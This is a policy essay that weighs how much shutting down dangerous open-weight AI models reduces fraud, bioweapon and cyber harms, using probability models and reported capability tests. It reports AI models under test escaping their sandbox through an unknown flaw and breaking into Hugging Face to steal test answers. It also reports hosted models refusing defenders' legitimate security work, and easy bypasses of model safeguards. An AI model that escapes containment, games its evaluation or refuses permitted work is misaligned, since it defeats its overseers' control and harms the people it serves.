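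## How much harm an incomplete shutdown prevents

Even if cloud companies found and switched off every rented server running a dangerous model, some people would keep using it on their own machines. Most takedowns since Napster have had a similar result, greatly reducing the number of users without eliminating them. Whether that is good enough depends on whether causing the harm requires many users or only one.

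### Harms that need many users and harms that need one

Fraud grows with the number of people who commit it. If 1,000 fraudsters use a model and 200 of them stop, fraud will fall by roughly 20%, unless the others take over their victims. The same is true of sexual deepfakes. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Each person who stops making it reduces the amount produced, even if many others continue.

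A biological weapon is different, because one capable person could do as much damage as a hundred. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so few people could use this help. But a takedown that stopped 99 of 100 such people might not reduce the damage.

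The harm from cyberattacks can depend on how many groups carry them out or on what a single group can do. Ransomware attacks on small companies increase with the number of gangs, but one group that disabled a national payment system could do more damage than all of those gangs together.

As a hypothetical example of the first kind, suppose a model has 1,000 users, 50 of them malicious. A takedown stops 95% of the ordinary users, who have little reason to look for another copy, but only 20% of the malicious ones.

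| | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 950 | About 48 | 95% |
| Malicious users | 50 | 40 | 20% |
| All users | 1,000 | About 88 | 91% |

If everyone uses the model equally often, total use falls by 91% but harmful use falls by only 20%. Malicious users go from 5% of all users to almost half. These percentages are made up, but the evidence on who kept using Tornado Cash also suggests that malicious users are less likely than others to stop.

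A takedown that cuts fraud by only 20% still spares 100 victims a month if each malicious user cheats ten people a month. But it also stops about 90 ordinary users for each malicious one, so it does more good than harm only if the average malicious user causes over 90 times as much damage as the average ordinary user loses by being cut off. If each fraudster steals $50,000 a year, the limit is about $550 a year per ordinary user. Ordinary users would probably lose less than that if they could switch to a similar model, but a company that had built its products around the banned one could lose much more.

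### When one holder is enough

For a harm that one person could cause, the useful number is the chance that at least one holder succeeds. If each of *n* malicious holders has a chance *p* of causing a disaster, and their chances are independent, then:

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each holder independently has a 1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is about 99% with 500 holders, 40% with 50 and 5% with 5. The takedown in the example above, which left 40 of 50 malicious users, would lower that chance from 40% to 33%.

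A takedown can therefore prevent many disasters and still leave at least one almost certain. Cutting the number of malicious holders from 5,000 to 500 would reduce the expected number of disasters from 50 to 5, but the chance of at least one would still be about 99%. If even one disaster would be intolerable, nearly all of the benefit comes from removing the last few hundred holders. The chance would fall below 10% only if ten or fewer malicious holders remained. Investigators might achieve that with a leaked model that only a few people have, but could hardly do so with one that anyone has been able to download for months.

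The formula assumes that each holder succeeds or fails independently of the others, but all of them depend on the same model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is good enough to help with a biological weapon, and that if it is, each holder has a 10% chance of succeeding. Each holder's overall chance is still 1%, but the totals change considerably.

| Malicious holders | Independent chances | Success depends on the model being good enough |
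|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 10% |
| 50 | 40% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 4% |

If a model is capable enough to do serious harm, 50 holders are almost as dangerous as 500, so a takedown that removed 90% of 500 holders would achieve almost nothing. If it isn't, the number of holders doesn't matter. The most important question is therefore whether the model is that capable, and testing it before release could answer that.

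Holders also differ in skill. Suppose five of the 50 each have a 9% chance of causing a disaster and the other 45 each have a 0.1% chance, for an average of about 1%. If a takedown stops 40 of the less skilled holders, the chance of a disaster falls only from 40% to 38%. Stopping the five skilled ones instead would lower it to about 4%. Arresting a few capable people could therefore reduce the risk much more than deleting thousands of copies, if police knew who they were.

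One attempt can also change the odds that the next one succeeds. An attacker who publishes working code makes the attack easier for everyone else, while a failed attack may prompt companies to fix the weakness before anyone tries again.

### Whether controlling weights is futile

Some people think that such calculations are pointless because nobody can control weights for long. Alec Muffett, a security engineer who started out on large computers in 1985, makes this case in an essay (Muffett, in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*). It responds to a study that advised AI companies to store their weights on a few closely monitored systems and let fewer employees use them. Muffett considers this good advice for protecting a personnel database but useless for AI models. The argument has four steps:

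1. Attempts to control the source code of the Unix operating system, strong cryptography, and copied music and films all failed.
2. Weights are spreading in the same way. Less than two years after the first major leak, hobbyists were running models with 671 billion parameters on $1,500 PCs.
3. A free alternative eventually makes the secret worthless. AT&T let universities see Unix's source code under strict legal terms, which people largely ignored. Around 1995 the free system Linux became a credible replacement, and most commercial versions of Unix later died out.
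4. Companies and countries should therefore publish their work and stay ahead by innovating, because "a strategy based upon openness will eventually win".

Whether the earlier controls failed depends on what they were supposed to achieve. By Muffett's own dates, the restrictions on Unix lasted about 20 years, although people copied the code throughout. Delaying a dangerous AI model by 20 years would be a great success. But an illicit copy of Unix cost AT&T at most one sale, whereas one copy of a sufficiently dangerous model could lead to a disaster, so controls that leaked as badly as AT&T's might not be good enough.

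The usual reply to the second step is that few people can run the largest models. 4o4-ai summarises an argument by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that having the weights isn't enough without the computing power and software to use them. This is true of anyone who wants to serve thousands of customers or keep a large model entirely private, but less true of someone who can rent. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens would cost $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 at its developer's prices. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that removing the safeguards from GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, costs about $1,200. An attacker who rents access can keep costs low, but the company running the model can then read the requests and close the account.

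The comparison with Linux is also weak because volunteers could write an operating system on their own computers, but they can't train a model like GLM-5.3 at home. A free alternative exists only as long as some company pays to train a powerful model and then gives it away. So far some company always has, and Muffett's expectation that leading models would soon have free rivals has held up well. But the few companies that do this could decide to stop, or the governments that regulate them could make them stop.

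The last step is mainly about competition. Linux won, and the company that publishes the best model may win too, but winning wouldn't make the model safe.

Muffett's argument also leaves out convenience. Most people use whatever is easiest, which is why blocking many piracy sites at once moved some viewers to paid streaming even though the films were still online. Criminals value convenience too. GLM-5.2 came out on June 16, 2026, and nine days later Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get around its safeguards. Some of them would presumably have lost interest if the model had been hard to find or run. The most capable would have kept trying, so making a model less convenient helps much more against fraud than against a biological weapon.

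### What a few months are worth

Even if a capability will spread anyway, a takedown or a decision not to publish can still delay its spread. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI measured this delay for hacking by matching open-weight models with older hosted models that performed about equally well. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program, with five attempts at each, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model released four months earlier.

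AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. One attack had 32 steps across about 20 machines and would have taken a human expert roughly 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used only a few networks and nobody defended them. Together, the tests suggest a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released during most of 2025.

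The two hosted models that made the biggest advances came out in April 2026, and AISI cautioned that its results couldn't be used to predict how soon open-weight models would catch up with them. One was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations that defend software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported on September 29 that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities, a gap of about five months.

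GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of attacks on known browser flaws, slightly below Mythos Preview's 14%. On a harder test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Vonk also describes a day-long trial in which GLM-5.3, with less than an hour of supervision from a researcher, found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

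Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, even without any change to the weights. Its developer, Z.ai, had announced the model in August and planned to hold back the weights for about two weeks of safety work, which evidently didn't produce strong safeguards.

Anthropic sells competing models, so it has a commercial interest in making GLM-5.3 look dangerous. But the research group Epoch AI separately used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox, which supports Anthropic's main finding.

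Hosted models had also improved in the meantime. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on a test of building attacks and the newer Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. These scores aren't comparable with Anthropic's counts of complete attacks, but they suggest that defenders with access to the newest hosted model still had a better tool than attackers using the open one. As long as hosted models keep improving, defenders get a new head start with each release.

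The value of a delay depends on what defenders do with it. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) makes this point about export controls, which at best gain time. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 50 malicious holders each have a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. If nobody uses a six-month delay, the danger just starts later, and the chance of at least one disaster in the first year after release is still 40%. If defenders use the six months to fix enough software to halve each holder's chance, that figure falls to 22%. Halving the number of malicious holders would have the same effect, but the takedown in the first example removed only a fifth of them.

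In practice, defenders have found flaws much faster than they have fixed them. Organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that a single release of Firefox fixed 271 bugs found by the model. Few projects have as many developers as Firefox. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, whose developers had fixed 97, or 6%, in about seven weeks. At that pace, fixing the rest would take about two years. Most of these flaws would not be enough on their own to let an attacker into a system, and developers may have sped up since, but a five-month lead still looks short compared with two years.

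A fix also protects only people who install it. Anthropic notes on its security research site that a large share of real-world harm comes from publicly known flaws that have been fixed on only some devices. An extra month might therefore do more good if hospitals and small companies spent it installing updates than if researchers spent it looking for more flaws.

How much difference the five months made is disputed. In early October, over a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Nathan Lambert wrote that little had visibly changed and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. Lambert expected more attacks than before but no new kind of danger. Later that month, critical flaws in widely used software were announced in a rush that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert still largely defends the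 earlier view but admits to being nervous about it.

The evidence from both months is inconclusive. Defenders had spent five months making repairs before GLM-5.3 appeared, so the calm in September is weak evidence that a leak in April would have been harmless. An announcement of a flaw often means that a defender found it first. Lambert also notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox flaw, for example, a criminal would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website.

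Extra time helps less against other harms. A few months is usually too short to develop vaccines or stockpile protective equipment against a pathogen. Banks could use the time to add checks on unusual payments to prevent fraud, but they would need those checks whatever happened to any one model.

### What defenders lose

A shutdown that also takes the model away from defenders uses up part of their lead over open-weight models. After the American order of June 12, 2026, even approved organisations had to wait two weeks to get Mythos 5 back. If the lead was four to seven months, they lost roughly 7–11% of it. More than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless, and Krikorian argued that an export control can provide "friction and time" but that friction isn't safety. An order that left defenders' access in place would have been easier to justify.

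The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI models at Hugging Face showed that restrictions on open-weight models can hurt defenders too. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. The models then stole passwords and access keys and spread through several internal systems over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events.

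Hosted models' safeguards blocked the staff's attempts to analyse this log, so the staff ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own hardware. This also meant that the log and the stolen access keys in it didn't have to leave the company.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* explains that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with their refusals deliberately reduced. The models escaped from their isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw and broke into the Hugging Face database to get the test answers stored there. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the incident "very weird and unprecedented" (CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026)).

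Banning open-weight models would not have prevented this attack, because the attacker was not an open-weight model, and it would have taken away the tool Hugging Face used to investigate. That is a real drawback, but the evidence for it is a single incident, and Hugging Face already had suitable hardware and expert staff, which most companies under attack would not. The company also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models.

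Other defenders have had similar trouble. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that two leading hosted models refused to help the writer's team with security work on its own software. The refusals came from safeguards that can't reliably distinguish defenders from attackers, so the developers could reduce the problem by checking who their customers are. Anthropic already does this for Mythos. But a company in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply for access, and some companies will not want to send stolen passwords to an outside service.

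In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that restrictions generally hurt defenders more than attackers, because defenders are far more numerous, have far more chips and can check their own software before attackers see it. Saxe adds that skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation without AI, and that AI tools for deceiving people have been available for several years without transforming crime. Stout argues that a $200-a-month subscription is too expensive a way to protect billions of devices, whereas small open-weight models could check email and logs on many of them cheaply.

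These advantages matter most when defenders can act on what they find. Thousands of volunteers with good AI tools may still leave a flaw unfixed for months, and an attacker needs only one. Saxe's argument concerns skilled attackers and is little evidence about unskilled ones, who may gain the most from a model that does the difficult parts for them. In another essay, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe lists abilities that open-weight models give attackers, including running long romance and investment scams with little human supervision.

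A government that banned an open-weight model could let security teams keep their copies. The June order worked somewhat like that once officials drew up a list of approved organisations. For an open-weight model, however, such a list would have to include thousands of small companies or leave out the ones least able to afford an alternative. A longer list would also mean more places from which someone could steal or share a copy. That would add little danger if thousands of people had already downloaded the model, but it could undo the takedown if only a dozen had.
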